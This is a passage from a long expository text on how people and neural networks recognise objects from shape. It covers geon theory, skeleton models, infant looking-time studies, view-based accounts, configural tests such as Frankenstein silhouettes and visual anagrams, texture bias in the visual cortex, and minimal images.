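Two geons can therefore form 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 75,000, different objects, and three geons can form about 154 million. Biederman generously estimates that a person knows 30,000 kinds of object, counting distinct types within a category. If each kind used three geons, only about one three-geon combination in 5,000 would belong to a familiar object. Even a change to a geon or a relation should then rarely turn one familiar object into another, though the cup and pail are an exception.

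This argument assumes that familiar objects are spread fairly evenly over the possible combinations, but many are not. Cats, dogs and foxes have much the same parts in much the same places and differ mainly in proportions, which a description in geons leaves out. The theory therefore explains stable recognition better for mugs than for cats, or at least implies that recognizing a cat depends more on the finer details of its shape.

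Biederman's experiments support the idea that people can recognize an object from a few of its parts. In one, 48 people named line drawings of 36 objects, each shown for 100 milliseconds and followed by a mask. The drawings had between two and nine parts, and some versions left parts out. When objects that needed six or nine parts to look complete were drawn with only three or four, people were almost 90% accurate. An airplane, for example, had only its body and two wings. The experimenters kept the largest or most distinctive parts, so the result does not show that any three parts would be enough.

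Surface features such as colour added little to recognition. In a separate comparison, people named colour photographs 11 milliseconds faster than line drawings but made 3.9% more errors. Colour gave no extra help with objects that have a characteristic colour, such as bananas. This agrees with Burgert's finding that removing colour or smoothing surfaces barely affects people's recognition of objects, though Biederman warns that colour and texture may matter more when edges are hard to see.

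In geon terms, the chipped mug is still a cylinder with a curved handle on its side. Without the handle, only the cylinder remains. It matches a tumbler or a tin at least as well as a mug, so the viewer may call it one of those instead.

### Deleting pieces of the outline

A chip removes a short stretch of edge, but Biederman tested much larger losses. His theory predicts that the position of a gap matters more than its length. People can fill in a gap if the edges on either side line up along a straight line or smooth curve. The same process should hinder recognition if the gap is at a joint and the loose ends happen to line up across it, because the viewer would join the edge of the handle to the edge of the body and fail to see them as separate parts.

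In the first experiment, people tried to name 35 objects from drawings with gaps. In one version of each drawing, viewers could restore the parts by continuing the remaining lines. The other version lacked an equal amount of edge, but at the joints between parts, and the loose ends lined up across the joints. The median error rate for this second version was 100%. Viewers mostly said they didn't know what the object was and rarely guessed a wrong one. Looking for five seconds did not help, and even people who had already seen and named the intact drawings made errors more than 60% of the time.

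That experiment changed several things at once, because the second version also had altered corners and, in places, misleading symmetry. Biederman and a colleague therefore ran another experiment with 18 objects. They deleted 25%, 45% or 65% of the outline, either from the middle of edges or at the corners, without letting the loose ends suggest false parts.

| Missing edge | Display time | Naming errors |
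|---|---|---|
| Middle of edges, 65% of outline | 100 ms | 31% |
| Corners, 65% of outline | 100 ms | 54% |
| Either place, up to 65% of outline | 750 ms | Under 10% |
| Joints, with loose ends lined up across them (first experiment) | 5 s | Over 75% |

Missing corners impaired recognition more than missing middles of edges when the display was very brief, but people could overcome either loss with more time. Recognition fails when the remaining lines lead the viewer to join the wrong pieces, not simply because there is a gap at a joint.

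Filling in also takes time. In the first experiment, people made errors on 65% of the restorable drawings when they saw them for 100 milliseconds, although they could name intact drawings almost perfectly in that time. Biederman estimates that filling in takes around 200 milliseconds, which is about as long as many studies comparing people with networks show each image.

These results are better evidence that people recognize objects by their parts than that those parts are geons. Biederman acknowledges that none of the experiments tested his set of 36 shapes or whether the number of shapes is limited. A theory with different parts but the same rules for joining edges would predict much the same errors.

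### Skeletons that ignore small bumps

Another way to describe a shape is by its skeleton, a set of lines that run through its middle. In the 1960s, Harry Blum proposed a version called the medial axis, which consists of every point inside the shape that has two or more closest points on the outline. If the shape were a field of dry grass and its whole edge were lit at once, the fires would meet along the medial axis.

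The medial axis is compact, and its main branches often correspond to limbs or other parts. Some evidence suggests that vision uses something like it. Feldman and Singh (2006), in *Bayesian estimation of the shape skeleton*, cite experiments in which people were more sensitive to contrast and position near the middle of a shape, and recordings in which cells in the primary visual cortex responded more strongly there.

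But Blum's axis is very sensitive to small changes in the outline. The axis of a strip 40 mm wide runs along its centre. If one side has a bump 1 mm high and 2 mm wide, any point inside the strip directly below the bump's peak is equally far from the two places where the bump meets the straight edge. No other point on that side's outline is nearer, so every such point between the bump and the centre line lies on the axis. The bump therefore adds a branch about 20 mm long. A bump half as high adds one almost as long, so you cannot tell from a branch's length whether it belongs to a real part.

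A chip causes a similar problem, because the outline turns a corner on each side of the gap and each corner produces its own branch. A chipped mug can therefore differ from an intact one by two long branches in Blum's description, even though the change looks slight to a viewer. A ragged outline would add a branch for every jagged point.

Feldman and Singh replaced Blum's geometrical definition with a question about probability: which skeleton is most likely to have produced this outline? They imagine "ribs" growing from both sides of each line of the skeleton, roughly at right angles to it. The expected length of the ribs changes gradually along the line, but each rib also varies a little at random in length and direction. The tips of the ribs form the outline. Bayes' rule then gives

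p(skeleton | shape) ∝ p(shape | skeleton) × p(skeleton)

The last term is the skeleton's prior probability, which is its probability before the shape is seen. It is higher for skeletons with few, fairly straight branches. The term before it measures how well the skeleton accounts for the outline. An extra branch usually improves the fit but lowers the prior probability, so the method keeps the branch only if the product of the two terms increases.

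Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns the product into a sum of costs:

total cost = cost of the skeleton + cost of the outline given the skeleton

Suppose a new branch adds 12 units to the first term. If a branch for the chip reduces the second term by 4 units, the total rises by 8, so the method rejects the branch and treats the chip as random variation in the length of a few ribs. If a branch for the handle reduces the second term by 150 units, the total falls by 138 and the method keeps the branch, so removing the handle would change the object's description.

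Feldman and Singh tested their method on a human figure with noise along the outline of only one arm and one leg. Smoothing the whole figure equally, by enough to clean up those limbs, could erase detail elsewhere. Their method recovered much the same skeleton as it did for the clean figure. They judged the results by whether the skeletons looked natural, which is weaker evidence than an experiment in which viewers marked the parts themselves.

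Feldman and Singh's model also helps to explain the minima rule. It never calculates curvature, but the places where one branch's ribs end and another's begin tend to lie near negative minima. The model can depart from the rule where other evidence outweighs a bend, as it may for the snake. It also provides a reason for ignoring a particular notch, whereas the minima rule depends on the viewer having already found the right scale. Feldman and Singh add that in some contexts a notch may be better treated as a bite taken out of the object, so prior knowledge may still affect how the object is divided.

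### Infants and unfamiliar objects

Adults have seen so many labelled objects that it is hard to tell whether they learned to rely on overall structure or always did. In *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022) therefore tested 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months. At that age, infants understand perhaps seven words, and about ten common objects dominate what they see.

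Each infant repeatedly watched a video of one unfamiliar, rotating object until their interest declined. They then saw two new objects. Both had differently shaped parts from the first, but only one had the same skeleton. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new. In the first experiment, 25 of 34 looked longer at the object with the different skeleton. In the second, the objects also shared a rough layout, with two parts on either side of a third, and 33 of 48 infants looked longer at the one with the different skeleton.

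When the object with the same skeleton came first after the repeated videos, most of the infants looked at it longer than they had been looking at the original. So they noticed that the surface form of its parts had changed, but they still treated it as more like the original than an object with a different skeleton.

A theory based only on geons has difficulty explaining this. The new parts differed in the nonaccidental properties that define geons, so Biederman's description should have changed for both test objects. The second experiment also shows that the coarse relations between parts cannot be the whole explanation. Infants may still use geons as well, and looking times do not show how adults name familiar objects.

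Ayzenberg and Lourenco ran the same videos through several computer models. Four were networks: a ResNet trained on ImageNet, another trained on Geirhos's stylised photographs, CORnet-S, which is modelled partly on the primate visual system, and one trained without labels on videos recorded from infants' viewpoints. The others calculated a medial axis, compared pixels, or estimated motion. For each model, they trained a small program to reproduce the model's output for the first object, then used the program's error on the new objects as the equivalent of an infant's looking time.

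In the first experiment, all the models did better than chance, but the infants and the skeleton model did better than all four networks and the pixel comparison. Stylised training, which had made a ResNet favour shape over texture, did not raise a ResNet's performance to the infants' level. Evidently, a network can favour shape over texture without recognising a shared structure as well as infants do when the parts have changed.

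Neither the infants nor the skeleton model reliably outperformed the motion model, and the motion model did not reliably outperform the networks. Since the objects rotated, motion may have helped the infants work out the objects' shape. The objects were also designed to have clear, controlled skeletons. The study is good evidence that infants can generalise over structure with little experience, but weaker evidence that they calculate only a skeleton.

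### Stored views instead of parts

Other psychologists doubt that people describe objects by their parts. Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff argued that people store several views of an object, each as a set of image features seen from a particular direction. In their account, a viewer recognises an object by finding the stored view that best matches it, with some allowance for views that fall between stored ones.

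The main evidence for view-based theories is that rotation often makes recognition harder. People who have learned new objects from certain angles are usually slower and less accurate when they see them from other angles, and their performance tends to worsen with distance from the nearest familiar view. If people recognized objects by their geons, rotation should not have this effect as long as the same geons remained visible. View-based theories also don't require the difficult step of extracting solid parts from a photograph, and stored views can capture the differences in proportion between an apple and a pear or a cat and a fox.

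Biederman and Bar (1999) argued that how much rotation impairs recognition depends on how the objects differ. They asked people whether two pictures showed the same unfamiliar object, which was sometimes rotated between pictures. Rotation impaired performance only slightly when the objects differed in a nonaccidental property, such as whether an edge was straight or curved. It impaired performance much more when they differed only in a measurement, such as length or degree of curvature, although both kinds of difference were equally easy to detect without rotation. Experiments that use objects with the same kinds of parts may therefore make recognition seem more dependent on viewpoint than it is in everyday life.

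*Comparing view sensitivity in shape discrimination with shape sensitivity in view discrimination* (Lawson and Bülthoff, 2006) reports picture-matching experiments in which changes of view and changes of shape both affected people's answers. When the task was to detect a change in shape, shape had more influence than view. These results fit neither complete independence from viewpoint nor direct comparison of the images.

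Stored views can also explain why a local change has little effect on recognition. A chip in a mug alters a few features of a view, while the rest still match. Removing the handle alters more features, at least in a side view. If the body of the mug hides the handle, removing it does not change the image, so the stored view from that direction should match as well as before. A theory of parts can also explain these cases as partial matches, so the mug example does not favor either theory.

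Biederman's drawings are a better test. He shows that people can recognise an object from very little of its outline if the remaining pieces let them restore the parts, but not from considerably more outline if the ends line up in the wrong way. The amount of outline that survives therefore cannot explain recognition. A view-based theory can explain this result if its features include how edges continue and connect, but not if they are only a list of edge fragments. When connections count as features, the misleading drawings add false features as well as removing real ones.

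### Part boundaries in networks

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations between brains and deep networks*, tested whether networks give natural parts the same importance as people do. They compared how far apart a network's internal responses to different images are with how similar those images look to people. To a person, an object cut at a natural joint looks more like the whole object than one cut elsewhere. Networks trained to recognise objects did not show this pattern.

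Training on objects did produce some other effects seen in people, such as a tendency to confuse mirror images. But the networks showed no effect of natural parts, which fits VGG-19's success with Baker's scrambled silhouettes. The test measured the similarity of whole images, so a network may still respond strongly to a particular part. Networks trained on labelled parts may also behave differently. In an ordinary network, a missing handle can lower the score for "mug" because the handle's edges and surface are evidence for that label, but a chip with sufficiently misleading edges could lower it just as much.

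## The arrangement of parts

A description by parts has to record where the parts are as well as what they are. If someone moved a cat's ears to its belly and its tail to its nose, every part would still be there, but few people would accept the result as a cat. Rearranging the pieces of an image impairs recognition less when each piece reveals more about the object. At a glance, people could name few of the silhouettes that Baker's team had scrambled. But they lost little accuracy on the photographs that Burgert's team had cut into nine tiles and shuffled, probably because one tile can show an eye, a paw or a stretch of fur. A good test of arrangement therefore needs pictures that people can't identify from individual pieces.

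### Silhouettes rejoined the wrong way

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022), Nicholas Baker and James Elder used animal silhouettes to test how the arrangement of parts affects recognition. There were nine possible answers (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf), so guessing would be right 11% of the time. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped one half from left to right, and rejoined the halves. On a bear, this puts the head above the hind legs. The procedure keeps every part of the animal and disrupts the outline only where the halves meet.

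*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2023) reviews the results. People were less accurate on these "Frankenstein" silhouettes than on intact ones, while networks were equally accurate on both. The networks included vision transformers, a ResNet trained on Geirhos's stylised photographs, and CORnet, whose recurrent connections let a layer process its own output again. Neither a stronger preference for shape over texture nor a design that can combine distant parts of the image made a network sensitive to the misalignment.

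Baker and Elder also moved the two halves apart without flipping either, which adds a straight edge along each side of the cut. People and networks both did worse, so a new local edge affected the networks even though a new arrangement did not. When the silhouettes were shown upside down, people and networks were again less accurate, but people's accuracy fell less for the Frankenstein silhouettes than for the intact ones. Turning a picture upside down seems to impair people's use of the overall arrangement, much of which the Frankenstein silhouettes had already lost.

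One weakness of the method is that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing. But that would hide an effect in people as well as in networks, and people did show one. A more serious objection, from Jarvers and Neumann, is that the networks had learned from photographs. A network might use both arrangement and local shape to recognize objects in photographs, but perhaps only its detectors for local shape still work on a plain black figure.

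### Relations and templates

A visual system can store the arrangement of an object's parts in two broad ways. A template records the position of each part, and the viewer compares a new image with it by measuring how far the parts have moved. A relational description lists relations between parts, such as "above" or "joined to the side of". Biederman's theory of geons uses this kind of description.

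Suppose a figure consists of two small discs side by side, with the left one 4 millimetres higher than the right. Moving the left disc down by 8 millimetres puts it 4 millimetres below the right one, while moving it up by 8 millimetres puts it 12 millimetres above. In a template, the two changes are the same size, but a relational description changes only in the first case, from "above" to "below".

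Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, used this contrast to compare people with convolutional networks. When they deformed objects in precisely controlled ways, the number of changed relations best predicted people's responses. The networks were equally sensitive to all the changes, as a template would be.

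Malhotra's team changed the training images so that only the relations between parts indicated the category, but the networks did not become more sensitive to relations in general. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that learning to label images is not enough to produce human shape perception. In their view, people use the retinal image to work out what the object in the world is like, and treat a changed relation as a change to that object. A slight shift of one part may instead come from a different pose or viewing angle.

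People may still acquire some of this sensitivity through experience. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* cites evidence that children rely on local features until 18 to 24 months, when they begin to recognise objects by their global shape. The infants in Ayzenberg and Lourenco's study were younger, but they only had to notice that two unfamiliar objects shared a structure, which is a different task from recognising a familiar object. The feature-scrambling paper also argues that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations. This is compatible with Malhotra's result if the networks learn the relations that help with a task without becoming sensitive to other kinds.

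### Same, inside and more

Experiments with simple patterns point to the same difficulty. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Baker, Garrigan and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to judge three relations that people notice with little effort. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

The first task was to judge whether two blobs in a picture had the same shape. The researchers made 20 blobs by pushing ten points on a circle in or out and drawing a smooth curve through them, then produced 20,000 pictures with the blobs in different positions and sizes. When they retrained only AlexNet's last layer, its accuracy was 54.4%, so its training on photographs had taught it almost nothing about whether two shapes matched. Retraining every layer apparently raised accuracy to 82.2%, although the paper's abstract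 gives that figure for retraining only the last layer. Accuracy fell nearly to chance on new blobs.

The second question was whether a dot lay inside or outside the only closed figure in a field of loose contour fragments. Retraining only the last step left the networks at chance. Retraining every layer brought accuracy to 74%, and to about 66% on two new kinds of figure, but follow-up tests indicated that the networks were not using enclosure to answer. The third question was whether the polygon with a dot in it had more sides than the polygon next to it. The networks learned this for shapes with three to five sides but performed at chance on shapes with six to ten. People learned each relation from a few examples and easily applied it to the new displays.

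Baker and colleagues attribute the failures to convolution, because each filter's output depends on the particular values in one neighbourhood. But a square can be made of green dots, crosses or anything else, in any position, as long as the elements are arranged correctly relative to one another, so a network can learn about the dots without learning about squares. None of these tasks involved naming objects, so they are only indirect evidence about category judgements. But they make it less likely that the networks failed on the Frankenstein silhouettes merely because silhouettes were unfamiliar, since here the networks trained on thousands of pictures of the right kind.

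Jarvers and Neumann tested whether networks have an internal sensitivity to global shape that might not affect the final label. They compared the networks' internal responses to photographs with their responses to silhouettes whose local or global shape had been degraded. Purely feedforward convolutional networks did not combine shape across the whole object. Networks with recurrent connections, or with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, showed a weak selectivity for global shape. This selectivity appeared in the middle layers and faded before the final decision, which could explain why such networks still label a Frankenstein bear as a bear. Even in the middle layers, it was much weaker than the human result.

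### Two animals from sixteen pieces

In a stricter test from Harvard University, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because the pieces are identical, a viewer can identify the animal only from their arrangement.

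They made the pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. To make a wolf that could be rearranged into an elephant, for example, the program estimated at each step what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It also rearranged the pieces and estimated what to remove to make that version look more like an elephant. It then returned the second estimate to the original arrangement and combined the two estimates. Repeating this produces pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the pictures are in the style of black paint on a grey background and show the same nine animals that Baker and Elder used.

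The test has 72 pairs. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right ÷ all pairs

Random guessing would label both pictures correctly in 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or 1.2%. A network that added up the evidence from each piece separately, ignoring position, would score zero because it would give both pictures the same label and never get both right. Unlike shape bias, the score does not rise just because a network gives less weight to texture.

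Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table compares some of them with their accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Type and training | Correct on ImageNet | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | Convolutional, labelled photographs | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | Convolutional, labelled photographs | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Convolutional, labelled photographs | 61.3% | 5.5% |
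| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer, images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained on images and text, matched SigLIP's 77.8%. The best networks came close to the human score. The human viewers saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose among nine icons. Their viewing time was nearly four times as long as in most of the experiments with altered photographs, so the comparison does not show what people can do in a single brief glance.

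ViT and SigLIP share the same basic design and are almost equally accurate on photographs, but their anagram scores differ by 54 percentage points. Neither photographic accuracy nor the transformer design by itself therefore accounts for sensitivity to arrangement. Shape bias does not account for it either. Stylised training increases shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.64 across all the networks. Doshi's team also examined which image areas most influenced a ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs. These were often small, richly textured fragments, so the network had not learned to use the whole figure.

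Moving the pieces creates new patterns along the seams, and a network might recognise the animal from those patterns. BagNet serves as a control for this possibility because it bases its answer on small squares scored separately. About three quarters of the 33-pixel squares in one of these pictures cross at least one seam, yet BagNet got only four of the 72 pairs right. Local patterns at the seams are evidently not enough, at least for a network that learned its local patterns from photographs.

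ViT's low score of 23.6%, however, might reflect general trouble with black-paint pictures as much as trouble with arrangement. A network that recognised each picture half the time, with independent successes in the two halves of a pair, would get both right in 25% of pairs. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can label single pictures from the set correctly, but so could a network that is right half the time. ViT's score also shows that it is somewhat sensitive to arrangement, since a network that ignored arrangement would get no pairs right.

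Their comparison of internal responses is better evidence. They used three kinds of picture pairs, with 60 pairs of each: different animals made of the same pieces, different animals made of different pieces, and the same animal made of different pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures made of the same pieces produced the most similar responses. Just past the middle of the network, responses to pictures of the same animal began to grow more similar, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered most in every layer. General trouble with the painting style would not by itself produce this difference between the networks.

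The reason some networks do so well is less clear. Doshi and colleagues credit training that forces a network to relate small areas to the whole. In DINOv2, for example, one copy of the network receives small crops of an image and learns to match the output of another copy that receives larger crops. Captions tend to describe whole scenes, so learning from them may also force a network to relate parts to the whole. Learning to fill in missing pixels did not have the same effect. This explanation is plausible, but the existing networks it is based on also differ in size and in the amount and kind of training data. Showing that the training method is responsible would require networks that differ only in that method.

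### How a transformer keeps track of position

Vision transformers make it possible to see where a network uses the arrangement of parts, because image patches can influence one another only through a step called attention. In this step, each patch takes in information from other patches, weighted by their computed relevance. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide.

Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer at a time. DINOv2's score fell sharply when each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away, an area roughly as large as one piece of the anagram. The drop was largest in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could receive information only from beyond that area. The low-scoring ViT depended less on distant patches. So DINOv2 recognises the animals by combining information across pieces, mostly in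 its middle layers.

A transformer also needs to represent where each patch is, since attention alone treats the patches as an unordered collection. The usual ViT adds a learned code for each position in the grid. Other versions represent the offset between two patches, such as "three to the left and one up", which is closer to a spatial relation than to a fixed location. Among models trained on labelled images, the standard ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% on the anagrams, a version with simple relative positions 38.9%, and versions with a method called rotary encoding between 48.6% and 52.8%. If their training was otherwise similar, how a network represents position can matter about as much as its type.

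*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) combines these pieces into an account of the mechanism. The researchers separated the part of each internal response that carries position from the part that carries content, and followed both through the layers. In high-scoring networks, the layout of positions stays intact into the deeper layers, while the content of each patch changes to reflect distant patches. A dark curve might at first be represented only as a curve, then as the edge of an ear once the network has incorporated information about the muzzle below it. When the researchers removed this influence of context in the middle layers, the score fell sharply.

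This resembles the relational descriptions that psychologists have proposed for people, but the resemblance may be superficial. Malhotra and colleagues found that people respond to the number of relations that change, and the anagrams do not test whether networks do the same. The anagrams rearrange many pieces at once, so a network could pass by matching the whole layout to something like a flexible template.

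### A puzzle from the visual cortex

Several areas of the visual cortex respond more to some categories of object than to others, such as faces more than tools, and researchers widely believe that object perception depends on them. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared these areas' responses to photographs with their responses to synthesised images that had similar features in scrambled arrangements. The areas barely distinguished the two kinds of image, even though people can easily tell them apart.

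Recordings from monkeys agree with this. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage in the pathway that supports object recognition. The experimenters varied the shape, surface texture and pose of objects independently. A program could reliably identify both shape and texture from the neurons' activity, but it identified texture more accurately than shape. When the experimenters used the activity to decide which of two images better matched a third, the result consistently favoured the image with the same texture over the one with the same shape, about as strongly as networks do.

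Such findings weaken an inference many researchers have made, that networks and the brain recognise objects in a similar way because the internal responses of networks predict activity in the visual brain quite well. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they looked at 200 photographs in three versions: the original, the object without its background, and a synthetic texture with no recognisable object in it. They then used responses from five networks, four convolutional and one transformer, to predict the brain activity. When people looked at the original photographs, network responses to the textures predicted their brain activity almost as well as network responses to the photographs. The predictions were most accurate when people were looking at the textures.

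*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title, and notes that making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably make them better at predicting brain responses. A network can therefore predict brain responses well without recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts, because the match may come mostly from texture-like representations that the network and the brain share.

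In older brain scans, the lateral occipital cortex, an area at the side of the visual cortex, responded more to intact objects than to scrambled ones. But scrambling a picture breaks up its smooth surfaces as well as moving its parts. *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* found that the lateral occipital cortex responds more strongly to smooth surfaces than to textured ones, while the earliest visual areas do the reverse. This pattern is much like the one for intact and scrambled objects, so some of the older effect may have had little to do with whether the parts were in the right places.

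People report the arrangement of parts without effort, so something in the brain must still register it. Later areas may do this. The monkey study suggests that IT provides texture-like features and that further processing, perhaps beyond IT, produces the preference for shape. Because the neurons did carry information about shape, later areas could give that information more weight instead of having to reconstruct it, much as retraining the last step of Cutler's vision transformer made it classify images by shape instead of texture.

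The result may also depend on what the viewer is doing. In *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) proposes that attention and engagement in a task select and combine the features that the visual cortex provides. The people in Loke's study only had to look at the images, and each image lasted only 100 milliseconds, so their brains may have done little of this combining.

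According to *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, the brain's responses to scrambled objects from different categories start out much like its responses to intact ones but do not last as long. Arrangement might therefore affect the later part of the response, after signals have had time to travel back from later areas. Jarvers and Neumann describe a theory of this kind, in which a first pass through the visual system extracts local features and recurrent connections then group them into an object. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not yet favour one over the others. All of them attribute the difference between people and ordinary networks more to what happens to features after they are extracted than to the features themselves.

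### What a small change leaves in place

Sensitivity to arrangement makes recognition less fragile under most small changes, even though it gives a viewer one more thing to get wrong. Suppose a viewer describes an animal by eight parts and the relation between each pair of them, which makes 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 relations. The table shows how many of the 28 relations different changes could affect.

| Change | Relations affected, out of 28 |
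|---|---|
| Ragged outline or new surface | 0 |
| One part covered | 7 |
| One part moved | Up to 7 |
| One half flipped, with four parts in each half | Up to 22 |
| All parts scrambled | Up to 28 |

A ragged outline alters every part a little, but the head stays above the legs and the tail stays at the other end. Covering one of the eight parts removes seven pairwise relations and leaves 21 that still fit the animal. Flipping one half can alter the 16 relations between the halves and the six within the flipped half, even though each part looks the same as before. For a system that adds up local evidence, the order of these changes from least to most disruptive is nearly reversed, because scrambling the parts leaves most of that evidence intact.

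The count is only an illustration, because relations differ in importance and nobody knows how many of them a viewer uses. Malhotra and colleagues found that people respond to the number of changed relations, which suggests that something like this count affects human judgements. But relations cannot fully explain recognition, since they hardly distinguish a cat from a fox. People can also use the pieces themselves, as they did with the shuffled photographs. When one source of evidence is poor, as with a cat's ragged outline or a wolf in sixteen ambiguous pieces, a person can use the other.

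Some networks now have both sources too, and this seems to help them. Across the 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, those with higher anagram scores coped better with visual noise (a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias). They also relied more on the object and less on its background. But noise covers the whole image and isn't designed to cause errors, so these correlations are little evidence of how a network would handle a sticker or an adversarial change. ResNet-50s trained to resist adversarial changes did not do noticeably better on the anagrams than ordinary ones, even when the training used larger changes. A network can therefore become more stable under low-norm changes without learning to use the arrangement of parts.

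## Small details that do change human judgements

A small detail can change what people recognise when the picture contains no other evidence to settle the matter. If an O gains a short tail, people read it as a Q. Someone who recognises a horse from the part visible through a gap in a fence may fail to recognise it when the gap moves slightly. A birdwatcher may identify a woodpecker as a different species because of the length of its bill. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* gives the example of a hammer, which its head alone would bring to mind far more readily than its handle, presumably because many tools have a similar handle.

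In each case, the detail carries most of the evidence that separates one category from its closest rival. For any visible feature, you can divide the probability of seeing it on an object of category A by the probability of seeing it on an object of category B. If the features are independent and the two categories were equally likely to begin with,

odds of A against B = ratio for feature 1 × ratio for feature 2 × ...

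Suppose a picture has six features, each ten times as likely on a dog as on a truck. Together they give odds of a million to one in favour of "dog". If someone alters one feature so that it favours "truck" by ten to one, the odds are still 10,000 to one for "dog". The ring in an O is equally likely in a Q, so its ratio is 1 and only the tail distinguishes the letters. Roughening the ring changes far more pixels than adding the tail, but leaves the ring's ratio near 1. A small fragment of a picture contains few features, so altering one can be enough to change the judgement.

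### Fragments with nothing to spare

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They first showed people a picture of a whole object. If at least half of the viewers named it, the researchers made five slightly reduced versions, four by cropping towards a different corner and one by lowering the resolution. They repeated this with every version that at least half of a new group could name. A minimal image is a fragment that at least half of its viewers could name, but whose five reduced versions all fell below that threshold. Each person saw only one version of a picture, since a larger one would have given the answer away. More than 15,000 people took part, mostly online.

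This procedure guarantees some drop at the last step, possibly only from 55% to 45%, but the drop was usually much larger. Ullman, in *Minimal Images Class*, gives examples in which one small reduction took recognition from 93% to 3%, from 79% to zero, and from 88% to 14%. The researchers call the difference between the two rates the recognition gap. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, the gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the computer models of the time, whose gaps also varied much more.

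Ullman's team concluded that people use features and processes that those models lacked. On their account, a viewer recognises a fragment by identifying its internal features and how they relate. A viewer might recognise a curve as a horse's neck because the shape above it is an ear, and if a crop removes the ear, the curve becomes unidentifiable. The multiplication above would then be wrong to treat the features as independent, because losing one makes others harder to interpret. A simpler explanation is that most people need about the same amount of evidence, so a slight loss leaves nearly all of them without enough. The recognition rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

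Timing gives some support to the first explanation. In a follow-up study listed on the Weizmann Institute's *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* page, Benoni, Harari and Ullman found that recognition of minimal images can keep developing for seconds. People need much less time to recognize a clear photograph. The extra time would make sense if viewers were testing different interpretations of the parts.

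Minimal images help explain why recognition of whole objects is so stable. Ullman reports an average of 16.9 minimal images per class of object and describes them as highly redundant with one another, although no part of any one image is redundant. A sticker on a horse's flank may spoil a few of these fragments, but any of the others could be enough to identify the horse. Someone looking through the gap in the fence may see only one fragment, so spoiling it could prevent recognition.

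### Fragile fragments in networks

*Five points to check* notes a weakness in the comparison with computer models. The researchers had selected the fragments using people's answers, so the two fragments in each pair lie on either side of the point where people fail. There is no reason to expect a network to fail at the same point. A fairer test would look for the points where the network itself fails.

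In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) tested three convolutional networks (VGG-16, Inception and ResNet) on squares cut from 500 ImageNet photographs. They cut out every possible square of a given size and recorded whether the correct label was among the network's top five. They called a square a fragile recognition image if moving it by one pixel or making its sides two pixels shorter changed the result.

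When the square's sides were 80% as long as the photograph's shorter side, ResNet changed between right and wrong on nearly 2% of squares under at least one way of shrinking them. When the sides were 20% as long, it did so on almost 8%. The closest equivalent of a human minimal image is a square that the network gets right but fails on after every possible shrink. About 0.4% of the smaller squares changed between right and wrong under every shrink.

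The researchers showed 40 fragile squares to one group of 20 people and the slightly altered versions to another. People's accuracy differed by an average of 14.5 percentage points between the two versions, while the network's confidence in the correct label differed by 56. Some of the human difference may be chance, since two groups of 20 can easily score 10 points apart even on equally easy pictures.

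Networks and people also fail in different places. On six of Ullman's pictures, using squares of the same size, Srivastava's team found an average of 13.4 minimal images for the network and 5.3 for people, and the areas they covered overlapped by less than 6%. In a picture of an eagle, people's minimal images centred on the head and wing, while the network's contained mostly background. Across all the tests, a tiny change turned a wrong answer from the network into a right one about as often as the reverse. This even split suggests that many squares lie close to a boundary between labels. If the network had failed because it had lost essential information, most of the changes should have gone from right to wrong.

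A network might also be sensitive to an object's exact position. To test this, the researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and made position matter less by widening the area over which one layer keeps only the strongest response. Moving a small picture by one pixel on a black background then changed the label in 10% of cases, down from 75%. But about 65% of the 12-pixel squares were still fragile. Moving the square changes what is visible along its border, so the network receives slightly different evidence as well as a shifted picture.

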